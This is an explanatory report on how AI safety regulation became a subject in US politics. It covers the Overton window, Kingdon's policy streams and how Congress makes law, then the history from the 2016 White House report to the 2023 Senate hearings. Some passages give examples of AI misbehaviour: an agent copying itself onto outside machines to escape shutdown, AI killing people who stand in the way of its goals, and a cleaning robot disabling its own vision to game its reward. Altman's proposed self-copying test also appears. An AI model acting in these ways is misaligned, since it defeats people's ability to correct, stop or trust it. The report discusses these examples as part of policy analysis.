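# How AI safety regulation became a serious subject in US politics, and what has stood in its way

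## What the Overton window is and how a US safety law gets made

AI safety regulation in the United States consists of laws and proposed laws requiring developers of the most capable AI systems to guard against disasters those systems could cause. For years, officials in Washington treated these disasters as science fiction or a problem for later decades. As of December 2026, senators, party leaders and the heads of the largest AI companies discuss such disasters openly, but Congress has passed no law requiring those companies to take precautions.

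Political commentators would call the change in what officials can say a shift in the Overton window, the range of policies politicians can support at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. An idea inside the window can still fail to become law, because a committee chair, a single senator, a Senate minority or the president can each hold up a bill that most of Congress would accept.

### The risks in dispute

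Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies make them. The best-known American examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Because the leading models change quickly, lawmakers who want a lasting definition have mostly based it on the computing power a developer uses to train a model.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass deaths or comparable damage. For example, a small group without expert training could follow an AI model's advice to make and release a dangerous virus. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold for a catastrophe far lower than the word suggests, at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

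Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's servers might copy itself onto outside machines before engineers can shut it down, and keep working there. A law that only punishes misuse would do little to prevent this, because nobody meant harm.

Extinction risk, which many writers call existential risk, is the risk that AI leads to the death of all or nearly all people. The usual example is a large-scale loss of control, in which AI systems that already run factories and laboratories kill people because they stand in the way of some goal the systems are pursuing. Advocates have not always distinguished extinction risk from catastrophic risk. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts how members of that movement, which tries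 to work out how to do the most good, spoke for years of global catastrophes when they meant extinction, hoping to stay within respectable debate. The writer admits to having done the same.

### Overton's idea and its critics

Joseph Overton was a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he explained his idea to a colleague, Joseph Lehman, who named it the Overton window after Overton died in 2003. According to Lehman (2009), Overton arranged the possible policies on a subject along a line from least free to most free, and drew the line vertically to avoid confusion with left and right. At any one time, a group of neighbouring policies on that line is politically acceptable, and anything above or below it is risky for a politician to support. In schooling, for instance, almost no American politician wants to abolish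 public education or to force every child into a federal school. Vouchers, charter schools and ordinary school districts lie between those extremes.

On this view, politicians mostly choose among options that other people have set. The Mackinac Center calls them "more followers than they are leaders" and advises anyone with an idea outside the window to build support in the wider society first, through groups and institutions such as churches, the media and voluntary associations. Lehman thinks change happens in a fixed order, first in society, then in politics, then in policy. He allows that a rare leader can move the window alone, but he thinks most who try face a hard re-election campaign.

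The conservative commentator Joshua Treviño added the scale now usually used with the window: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and policy. Same-sex marriage moved through most of these stages within a generation. *The myth of the Overton Window*, in the policy newsletter Slow Boring, places it between unthinkable and radical in 1991 and at acceptable or even sensible by 2003, after which it became popular and, with the help of lawsuits, legal nationwide.

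Slow Boring tells that story to separate two theories that share a name. In Overton's version, as the Mackinac Center presents it, advocates make an honest case for an unpopular idea until enough people agree. In the version that spread through cable news and activist circles, advocates make an outrageous demand so that a lesser one looks moderate. Slow Boring finds no evidence that this second approach works. It notes that after calls to "abolish the police", Minneapolis's plan to remake its police force collapsed and Democratic leaders in Washington went quiet about police reform. The example is only suggestive, because murders also rose sharply in 2020 and could have reduced support for reform even without the slogan. Social scientists have since run experiments on whether radical groups help or harm moderate ones. Overton's own view is hard to establish. During the 2016 presidential campaign,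 The New Republic credited him with the view that arguing for something unthinkable works better than asking for small changes, but also noted that he never wrote the idea down.

A larger problem is that the Overton window describes shifts but doesn't predict them. Lehman's own article, for example, used the window in November 2009 to explain why key members of Congress were reluctant to back a big federal health care bill that the public seemed to dislike. Congress passed the bill four months later, and Democrats lost 63 House seats in the next election. Someone who believes in the window can take the bill's passage as proof that the window had moved and the lost seats as proof that it hadn't. Because the theory fits both outcomes, no one could have used it in 2009 to predict what would happen.

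*You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* makes the same complaint against people who plan their public statements around the window. It compares shifts in the window to price movements in markets, which are also real, but most people can't make money from stories about them. Its main example is AI, where it argues that a sudden jump in the technology moved the debate, rather than the careful vocabulary of the effective altruists. Prominent outsiders began to talk about extinction without the preparation that had supposedly been necessary. The essay concedes that this is also a story told in hindsight, and that the years of building credibility probably helped.

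Another objection, from The New Republic, was that by 2016 Republicans and Democrats each had their own window and the country as a whole had none. This matters for AI legislation because, under the Senate's rules, most bills need votes from both parties and so have to fit inside both windows.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon asked a narrower question than Overton and gave an answer that is easier to check. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of US federal policy on health and transport, he asked why a government acts on a subject at one moment and ignores it at another. As Cairney and Jones (2016) summarise his answer in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, three separate streams of activity run through politics, and policy changes markedly only when they meet during a brief window of opportunity.

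In the problem stream, a worsening statistic, a disaster or bad results from an existing programme can draw policymakers' attention to a condition. Somebody usually still has to persuade officials that the condition is a problem for government. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and recombine solutions, often for years and before anyone wants them. The proposals that last tend to be workable and affordable, fit the specialists' values and have some chance of winning a majority. The politics stream contains the parties, the interest groups and what Kingdon called the national mood, meaning public opinion as politicians perceive it.

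Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide?*, restate the theory as observable conditions. Policymakers must see a problem that deserves attention, at least one viable proposal must exist, and an elected leader must back it and be willing to gather a majority. A window then opens when a crisis or a bad indicator makes a problem urgent, above all when it threatens the government's re-election, or when an election or a change of mood brings in receptive people. Even a good, finished proposal cannot open the window by itself. Once a proposal reaches the agenda, the leader who takes it up must still assemble the votes, usually with concessions and package deals.

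For an AI safety bill, these conditions become three factual questions: whether an incident has made members of Congress fear losing their seats, whether there is a text that specialists think workable, and which committee chair or party leader is counting votes for it. These were the questions to check when OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the policy window was open. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products that can never do what their makers claim, supports giving weight to the question about incidents. It argues from American history that policymakers come round to regulation after several high-profile failures or harms to individual liberty, and seldom because of ethical argument.

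Kingdon's theory is easier to test than Overton's, but scholars have tested it less rigorously than its fame suggests. Cairney and Jones reviewed 41 applications that a specialist had picked as good examples. They found that few engaged seriously with wider theory and that some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's concepts. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cite the framework, of which 334 applied it. They report that researchers have answered such criticism with shared hypotheses and systematic tests. Political scientists also disagree about how quickly policy can change. Kingdon thought a proposal needed a long "softening up" before specialists would accept it. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose work Cairney and Jones compare with his, found cases in which attention shifted suddenly and policy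 changed radically without much preparation.

### From bill to law

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, which then goes to a committee. The committee's chair decides whether to take it up, and most bills get no further. AI bills often go to the Commerce Committee in the Senate and the Energy and Commerce Committee in the House. If the chair takes up a bill, the committee may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

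The Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent. The majority leader asks for the chamber's agreement to take up or pass a bill, and if one senator objects, the request fails. Senators seldom have to object in person, because they can tell their party's leader beforehand that they plan to. This informal practice is known as a hold. *"Holds" in the Senate* (2017), a report by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, explains that leaders usually respect holds, although no rule obliges them to, because a senator they ignore can filibuster, which means prolonging debate to prevent a vote, and use up scarce floor time. A senator may place a hold to kill a bill or to start negotiations.

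Outsiders often cannot tell who has placed a hold, because a senator can stall a bill without leaving a public record. The Senate adopted disclosure rules in 2007 and tightened them in 2011, and senators published 34 notices in 2015 and 2016. The Congressional Research Service warns against reading much into such counts, since senators can also object by telephone or in conversation, and it is unclear whether the rules cover those objections. Press accounts that blame a particular senator may rest on unnamed aides.

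To get past a filibuster, the Senate has to vote to end debate, which is called cloture. According to *Filibusters and Cloture in the US Senate* (2014), sixteen senators file a motion, the vote normally comes on the second day of session after that, and ending debate takes three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. Opponents of most bills can force this process twice, first over whether to take up the bill and then over the bill itself. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so nearly every contested bill needs votes from the other party. Budget bills can pass by simple majority under a special procedure, but its rules exclude provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget, including most safety requirements.

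A united majority in the House can pass what it likes, and the difficulty is getting a bill onto the schedule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the House Floor* (2018), the House usually gives individual bills privileged access to the floor through one of several procedures. In one of the two most familiar, the Rules Committee writes terms of debate that a majority then approves. In the other, the House suspends its rules and passes the bill by a two-thirds vote. The Speaker has great influence over both.

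Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Overrides are rare, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* says Congress must therefore typically accommodate the president's position earlier in the process. A president who dislikes an AI bill may never need to veto it, because sponsors who expect a veto will change the bill or drop it.

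Each Congress lasts two years, and when it ends, unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors have to start again. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The weeks between the November election and that date are the lame-duck session, in which members who have lost or are retiring still vote. Leaders use the time to pass bills they cannot postpone, such as the annual defence authorisation, and other members try to attach their own proposals to them. A bill passed late in the session does not become law if the president leaves it unsigned and Congress adjourns for good before the president's 10 days to act are up, as the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* notes. This is called a pocket veto, and Congress cannot override it.

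### What the president, the agencies and the states can do alone

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can tell agencies how to use powers and money they already have. President Biden's 2023 order on AI directed agencies to work on oversight and industry guidance, and President Trump's "Genesis Mission" order of November 2025 allowed them to share federal scientific data with technology companies. An order cannot create a crime, spend money that Congress has not provided, or impose a duty on a private company unless a statute permits it. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in 1952, when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills.

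Orders are also easy to undo, because a president can revoke them without a vote in Congress. *Regulating AI* (2026), a paper on state AI policy, describes how the Trump administration began to dismantle Biden's AI policies after the 2024 election, arguing that they were barriers to innovation.

Agencies face a similar limit. According to the Congressional Research Service, Article I of the Constitution grants all legislative power to Congress, so an agency can bind companies only where Congress has authorised it. The Food and Drug Administration can keep an untested drug off the market because a statute gives it that power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, has no comparable statute, so it depends on developers' cooperation. Another agency couldn't easily use an old law to regulate AI either. In a 2022 case about power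 plants, the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides questions of vast economic and political significance. A licensing system for frontier AI would probably raise such a question.

States can pass their own laws, but a federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Preemption requires an act of Congress or a regulation based on one, so an executive order alone is not enough. Congress can set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. It can also forbid state rules without replacing them. Developers who sell nationwide have an obvious reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty. Opponents of preemption reply that a ceiling with weak federal rules, or none, would remove the only binding rules available. *Regulating AI* reports that the Trump administration proposed a 10-year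 moratorium on state AI regulation and that Congress rejected it.

### Six stages of acceptance

Treviño's scale rates opinion, which is hard to observe and easy to dispute afterwards, so this report's measure is a series of public acts that anyone can look up.

| Stage | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| Raised without ridicule | An official names the risk in public, and opponents and reporters respond to the substance |
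| Taken up in official reports and hearings | A government report or a committee hearing treats the risk as a subject in its own right |
| Written into bills | A member introduces a text that would place a duty on frontier developers |
| Voted on | Members vote on that text in a committee markup or on the floor |
| Enacted | The president signs the bill or lets it become law, or Congress overrides a veto; in a state, the governor and legislature do the equivalent |
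| Enforced | A regulator or court orders a developer to comply, or penalises one that did not |

A mild proposal, such as a duty to publish safety plans, can be several stages ahead of a strict one, such as a ban on some kinds of training, and a state can be ahead of Congress. A proposal can also move backwards when a court strikes down a law or a new Congress repeals it. Some stages are much harder to reach than others. One member of Congress can introduce a bill without persuading any colleagues, but a vote usually requires the consent of a committee chair or a party leader. The number of AI bills in Congress is therefore poor evidence of support for them.

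## 2016 to 2022, when officials saw the risk as decades away

In October 2016, in its last months, the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what AI could do and what the government should do about it. A committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, wrote the report after five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses. Most of the report covers self-driving cars, drones, jobs, research funding and biased algorithms, and about a page covers machines more capable than people.

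On that page, the committee contrasted narrow AI, which handles one kind of task such as translation, with general AI, a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental work. It agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It described the fear that machines might improve themselves until people could no longer understand or control them, leaving humanity "extinct at worst". It added that this scenario had long appeared in science fiction and that some influential industry leaders had recently raised it. The committee concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

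### The argument that the policies are the same either way

Besides pointing to the long timeline, the committee argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It wanted the government to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems it could already see, and fund research on the later ones. If that is right, nobody has to settle how likely a catastrophe is before choosing present policies.

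The committee is right about some policies. The White House paper borrows examples from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a technical paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at one of the workshops and now runs Anthropic. In one example, a cleaning robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision. The robot's manufacturer would want to fix that fault, and so would anyone worried about a far more capable system gaming its instructions. Hiring technical experts into the agencies, which the committee also recommended, helps in both cases too.

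The argument is weaker for anything that takes years to build. A footnote gives expert estimates for the arrival of general AI that range from 2030 to centuries away. Congress needed to start work on a regulator with legal powers by about 2020 if 2030 was a real possibility, and had no reason to start if the fears were groundless. The committee also cited a survey in which half the AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 percent or more, and a review which found that technology forecasts reaching beyond ten years were rarely more accurate than chance. With forecasts that unreliable, a cautious planner would have prepared for the early dates as well as the middle ones.

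Reporting duties raise the same difficulty. The committee recommended that one of its subcommittees watch for milestones on the way to general AI, and that companies keep the government informed of their progress, including any milestones they expected to reach soon. Neither recommendation was binding, and the administration behind them left office three months later. Voluntary updates are enough if AI is an ordinary industry, but if it is a dangerous one, companies will be especially reluctant to share information when officials need it most. The committee had also warned that competition could make laboratories more secretive.

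The computer scientist Bill Hibbard expected AI to move beyond narrow tasks and eventually have a much greater impact than the White House anticipated, so he proposed different policies. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) demanded a public right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced system. He also wanted a federal effort to detect and analyse powerful AI, like the existing one for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

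The milestones were a sensible idea, and researchers at the workshops suggested several, including a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does, a single method that works across many applications, and skills that carry over from one task to another, such as from translating Spanish to writing poetry in Russian. By 2022 no robot could clean that well, but large language models had made the other two routine. No statute had required developers to tell the government that they had reached those milestones.

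Testing capacity also takes time to build. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told one workshop that because AI algorithms were so opaque, the best protection was to list the bad outcomes and write many specialised tests to rule them out. The federal government had no office dedicated to testing the most capable models until the Commerce Department set one up in late 2023.

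A detailed safety law written in 2016 would probably have aimed at the wrong technology, since researchers published the design behind today's language models only in 2017. This justifies the committee in holding off on rules about how to build AI, but not in going without a reporting duty or a testing laboratory, which would have cost little and could have shown officials that the forecast was going wrong.

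President Obama made a related assumption in an interview with Wired that appeared online on October 12, according to MIT News. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, quotes the interview in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Obama thought general AI was "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He thought it somewhat prudent to have benchmarks that would show it approaching. If it came in three or five decades, he said, later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out", though that depended on somebody maintaining those benchmarks.

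### What the public told the White House

MIRI also published excerpts from fourteen of the 161 public comments. It chose comments relevant to safety and the long term, and two came from its own staff, so the excerpts show the range of opinion better than they show how common each view was.

Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient, and that the danger to watch for was people using AI harmfully. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". He asked officials not to speak of a speculative risk as if it were a known one.

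Nate Soares of MIRI worried that a system might effectively pursue programmed goals that don't match what its designers intended. This was a different worry from the one the Chamber dismissed, and it doesn't require the system to be conscious or want to rebel.

The AAAI, a professional society of AI researchers, commented that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and it opposed curtailing research because of "false perceptions of threat". But it also called safety research urgent and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could keep up with them. It cited high-speed financial trading, where it said an arms race had already begun. Its suggestion about limits was closer to a regulatory proposal than anything MIRI offered. Manuel Beltran of Boeing thought general AI had "dubious benefits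 and ominous consequences".

Opinion on regulation varied much less. The White House reported that commenters generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at the time. MIRI agreed. Soares recommended against "broad regulatory interventions" because experts were so uncertain and AI could do so much good, and he asked for research into safety and control instead. Staff at OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute, another group concerned with long-term risk, also asked for research money. MIRI called the White House paper "very promising" when it came out. An official who followed the advice of some of the most worried people in the field would have had no reason to write a law, and no proposed text to start from.

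### Senator Cruz's hearing

On November 30, 2016, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". His office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as Congress's first hearing solely on AI. His opening statement was about economic growth and the danger of losing the lead to China or Russia, with a passing mention of "potential threats".

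Loss of control came up later, when Cruz mentioned SkyNet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, and asked whether Elon Musk was right that building AI might be "summoning the demon". The witnesses saw no imminent threat but agreed that it was time to start thinking about one, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016). Moore called current systems "idiot savants". Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said general AI was "ten to a hundred years away", as The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) reported.

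The written testimony went further. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman told senators that the field was already moving from narrow to general systems, which would need new kinds of tests. He asked the government to monitor the field and forecast its progress, and he compared AI safety to internet security, which designers had added as an afterthought at a cost companies were still paying. In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft noted the fear that smart systems might alter their own operating parameters. He treated this as a topic for research and added that new technologies might need best practices for testing and reporting.

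Two of the leading developers had raised measurement, testing and reporting at a Senate hearing six years before ChatGPT. According to CRA, the hearing's recurring theme was innovation, and its main recommendation was more federal money for basic research. CRA represents computing researchers, so it has an interest in that money, but Cruz's statement has much the same emphasis.

### Musk and the governors

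Musk made his case in person on July 15, 2017, at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, grinned as he asked Musk whether robots would take everyone's jobs (KQED, *Elon Musk Warns Governors*). Musk replied that people should be really concerned about AI, which he called "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*).

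*Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, a transcript on the legal blog e-Discovery Team, records Musk's argument for regulating AI early. He said governments normally regulate an industry only after many bad things have happened, the public has protested and companies have resisted for years. Society survived that approach with cars, aircraft and drugs because their failures harmed some people but did not destroy civilisation. With AI, Musk argued, a government that waits for the harm will act too late. He said a company could not slow down alone, because its competitors would "crush" it and its shareholders would ask why it was falling behind, so a regulator would have to slow every company at once. Musk was not neutral, as he ran a carmaker that was developing self-driving technology and co-chaired OpenAI.

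Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, told Musk he was surprised by the suggestion "to bring regulations before we know exactly what we're dealing with". His objection was fair, because Musk wanted companies to be allowed to proceed once the regulators were convinced a system was safe, and in 2017 nobody knew how to establish that for general AI. John Hickenlooper, then the Democratic governor of Colorado and now a senator, took the warning more seriously. In Spokane Public Radio's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he said he had thought about it more than anything else he heard that weekend, and suggested that governors of both parties work together on possible solutions.

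Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, disagreed with Musk, telling NPR that the desire to dominate comes from testosterone and has nothing to do with intelligence. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also criticised Musk's remarks, according to Fortune (2017).

### The 2021 commission and the 2022 Act

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as its chair. Its final report, in March 2021, was mainly about rivalry with China. In their opening letter, the chair and vice chair urged the country's leaders to make the down payment "to win the AI era". The chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* called on the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". The commission also worried about unreliable military systems and accidental escalation, and it wanted the United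 States, Russia and China to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Few of its recommendations dealt with the risk of developers losing control of a general-purpose system.

In December 2022, Congress enacted a law that mentions human extinction, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, as part of the annual defence authorisation. Its sponsors were Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who had sat beside Cruz at the 2016 hearing. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic and existential risks and to plan for protecting civilians. Its examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, and accidental or intentional dangers from emerging technologies, a category that includes AI.

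The Act imposes no duty on AI developers, which probably helps explain why it passed quietly. Although it is an enacted law, for AI regulation it counts as a commissioned study, the second stage of acceptance. The RAND Corporation did the assessment for the department and in 2024 listed AI as one of six hazards.

### Why so little followed

The belief that the risk was decades away is the best-documented obstacle to regulation. The White House committee, the president and the Senate's witnesses all gave it as a reason for calm, and they were repeating what most specialists believed. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group told the White House that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. The Edinburgh AI researcher Alan Bundy praised the White House paper for its "note of sanity", and wrote in *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”* (2017)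 that it "wisely ignores" the possibility that general AI will supplant humanity. Officials who overruled such people would have needed a reason, and they would have suffered the political damage from early rules while their successors got the benefit.

There had also been no accident in which people lost control of an AI system. With no victims or footage to show, Kingdon's problem stream held little besides warnings. Musk told the governors that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street. AI had already done visible harm of other kinds, which officials could and did investigate. The White House paper discusses sentencing software that apparently gave racially biased scores, and a photo-captioning program that labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla".

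The evidence on ridicule is mixed. Gizmodo's *Ted Cruz, Notable Human Man, Launches Investigation Into Artificial Intelligence* previewed the 2016 hearing with a joke about the robot theme park in Westworld, although its main target was Cruz. Mlot (2016), in *White House*, covered the Obama paper under a headline about not needing to worry about killer robots, and people in the White House briefing room laughed at a question about extinction as late as 2023. But the governors seem to have listened to Musk. Hickenlooper recalled that "you could have heard a pin drop", and the one laugh in the transcript comes when Musk admits he doesn't know what to do about robots outperforming everyone at work. Science fiction probably did more damage by giving critics the wrong argument to rebut than by inviting ridicule. The Chamber of Commerce argued against the idea of sentient machines and LeCun against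 the idea of power-hungry ones, but neither reply addresses Soares's point about a system that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal.

Congress had few staff who could judge between the two arguments. Its Office of Technology Assessment had written about 750 studies for members since the early 1970s, but the new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save money. From 2019, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, built up a science and technology team that took over some of the work. More expertise might not have changed Congress's view that the risk was decades away, since the White House had all the technical advice it wanted and its advisers held the same view. The shortage mattered more for the work that follows once legislators are persuaded, such as defining which models a law covers, choosing a threshold and checking what companies say about their own systems.

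## 2023 to mid-2024, when Congress began to listen

On March 30, 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked at the White House press briefing whether the government would regulate AI, as he said a thousand "of the world's smartest people" had just urged in an open letter. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles from the previous October. Doocy then said an expert at MIRI had written that without an indefinite pause on AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House transcript records laughter at that point and three more times before the subject changed. Jean-Pierre said that officials had a comprehensive process in place and were taking the matter very seriously, and she thanked Doocy for the drama. The next reporter introduced a question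 about an American journalist detained in Russia as "a little more serious topic". Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* presents the exchange with Doocy as comedy.

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI, signed by leading AI executives. The next day another reporter asked whether the National Security Council took it seriously. The council's spokesman, John Kirby, replied that AI held both promise and peril and that "we're taking this extremely seriously". The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records no laughter during this exchange, though it records some a few minutes later, when a reporter joked about the debt limit.

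The reactions to the questions differed more than the officials' answers did. Both Jean-Pierre and Kirby said that the administration was taking AI seriously, and neither promised a rule. Kirby spoke of perils in general without using the word "extinction." Doocy had asked his question in a way that invited laughter, while the reporter in May asked plainly. Still, a national security official had now given a serious answer to a question about human extinction, which was an early step toward the subject being accepted.

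### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, on March 14, 2023. Members of Congress could now try AI themselves instead of taking a specialist's word for what it could do. But when Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote on Twitter in March that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry and that the country wasn't ready for what was coming, AI researchers mocked him for misunderstanding how the model worked.

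The open letter that Doocy mentioned came from the Future of Life Institute. As Goudarzi (2023) recounts in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders urged laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading developer announced a pause, and no government ordered one.

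Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME on March 29, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. He expected everyone to die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions. Doocy's paraphrase left out that condition, so the prediction seemed to cover AI development of any kind. MIRI's position had changed a lot since 2016, when it advised the White House against broad regulation.

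Geoffrey Hinton was harder to laugh at, because he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. On May 1, 2023, The New York Times reported that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the paper that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further off, and that he no longer thought so. His change of mind mattered because officials had been calm in 2016 on the grounds that specialists told them the risk was decades away.

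Some officials were already worried about AI. Jen Easterly, who ran the federal cybersecurity agency, called it "the biggest issue that we're going to deal with this century", according to MeriTalk's *Leading AI Experts Warn on Risk of Extinction*. She compared it with nuclear weapons, which governments had controlled and had no incentive to use. On May 4 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and President Biden dropped in. Harris told them that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to make their products safe, according to PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress*.

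The one-sentence statement of May 30 said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists among the signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the same prize, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Goudarzi counted more than 350 signatures. Because the statement proposed no policy, people who disagreed about pauses, licences and timelines could all sign it, but a senator persuaded by it had no legislative text to introduce.

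### What senators asked on May 16

Two weeks before the statement, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee had questioned Altman; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising the reliability of current AI; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Blumenthal opened by playing a recording in which software imitated his voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology had not yet reached the public.

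The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows thirteen senators asking mostly about harms they could already picture. Hawley asked whether campaigns might use language models to predict and steer voters. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had used ChatGPT to write a song in the style of Garth Brooks and asked how OpenAI would compensate artists. Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked the model for a tweet about long lines at a Minnesota polling place, and it sent voters to an invented address. Alex Padilla asked about languages other than English, Jon Ossoff about children and police searches, and Cory Booker about a few large companies controlling the technology.

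Experience with social media explains much of this list. Senator after senator regretted that Congress had failed to regulate the platforms, and especially that it had shielded them from lawsuits under Section 230. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and he didn't want to miss the chance. This regret made senators of both parties willing to act early. It also led them to look for the harms they knew from social media, such as disinformation, lost privacy and damage to children.

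Extinction did come up when Blumenthal read Altman a line Altman had once written, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman went along with this and talked about jobs. Marcus said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and pointed out that Altman had never told the senators what was. When pressed, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction, though he signed a statement about it two weeks later.

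John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to asking directly. He told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and asked each for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman gave the most specific answer. He wanted an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence, tests a model must pass before release, and audits by outside experts. One of the tests, for loss of control, would check whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". No senator asked about it in the questioning that followed.

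Near the end of the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley read out a list of risks and asked whether he had missed anything. The list included lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections, but nothing involving mass deaths. Marcus had just remarked that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", though he did not think things had reached that point yet. Altman thought it was right to have spent the time on current risks but asked senators to prepare for more capable systems too. Blumenthal agreed that the greater danger might be nearer than many people realised. The headline of the press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), mentioned election integrity and company liability.

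### The case for a licence, and against one

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, made the hearing's simplest argument for licensing. He argued that nobody may build a nuclear power plant without a regulator's permission, and that AI could disrupt life at least as much. He wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" that could put a bad developer out of business. Altman and Marcus agreed. Marcus's model was the Food and Drug Administration, which requires a company to show that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it to the public. He also wanted the AI regulator to be able to recall products after their release.

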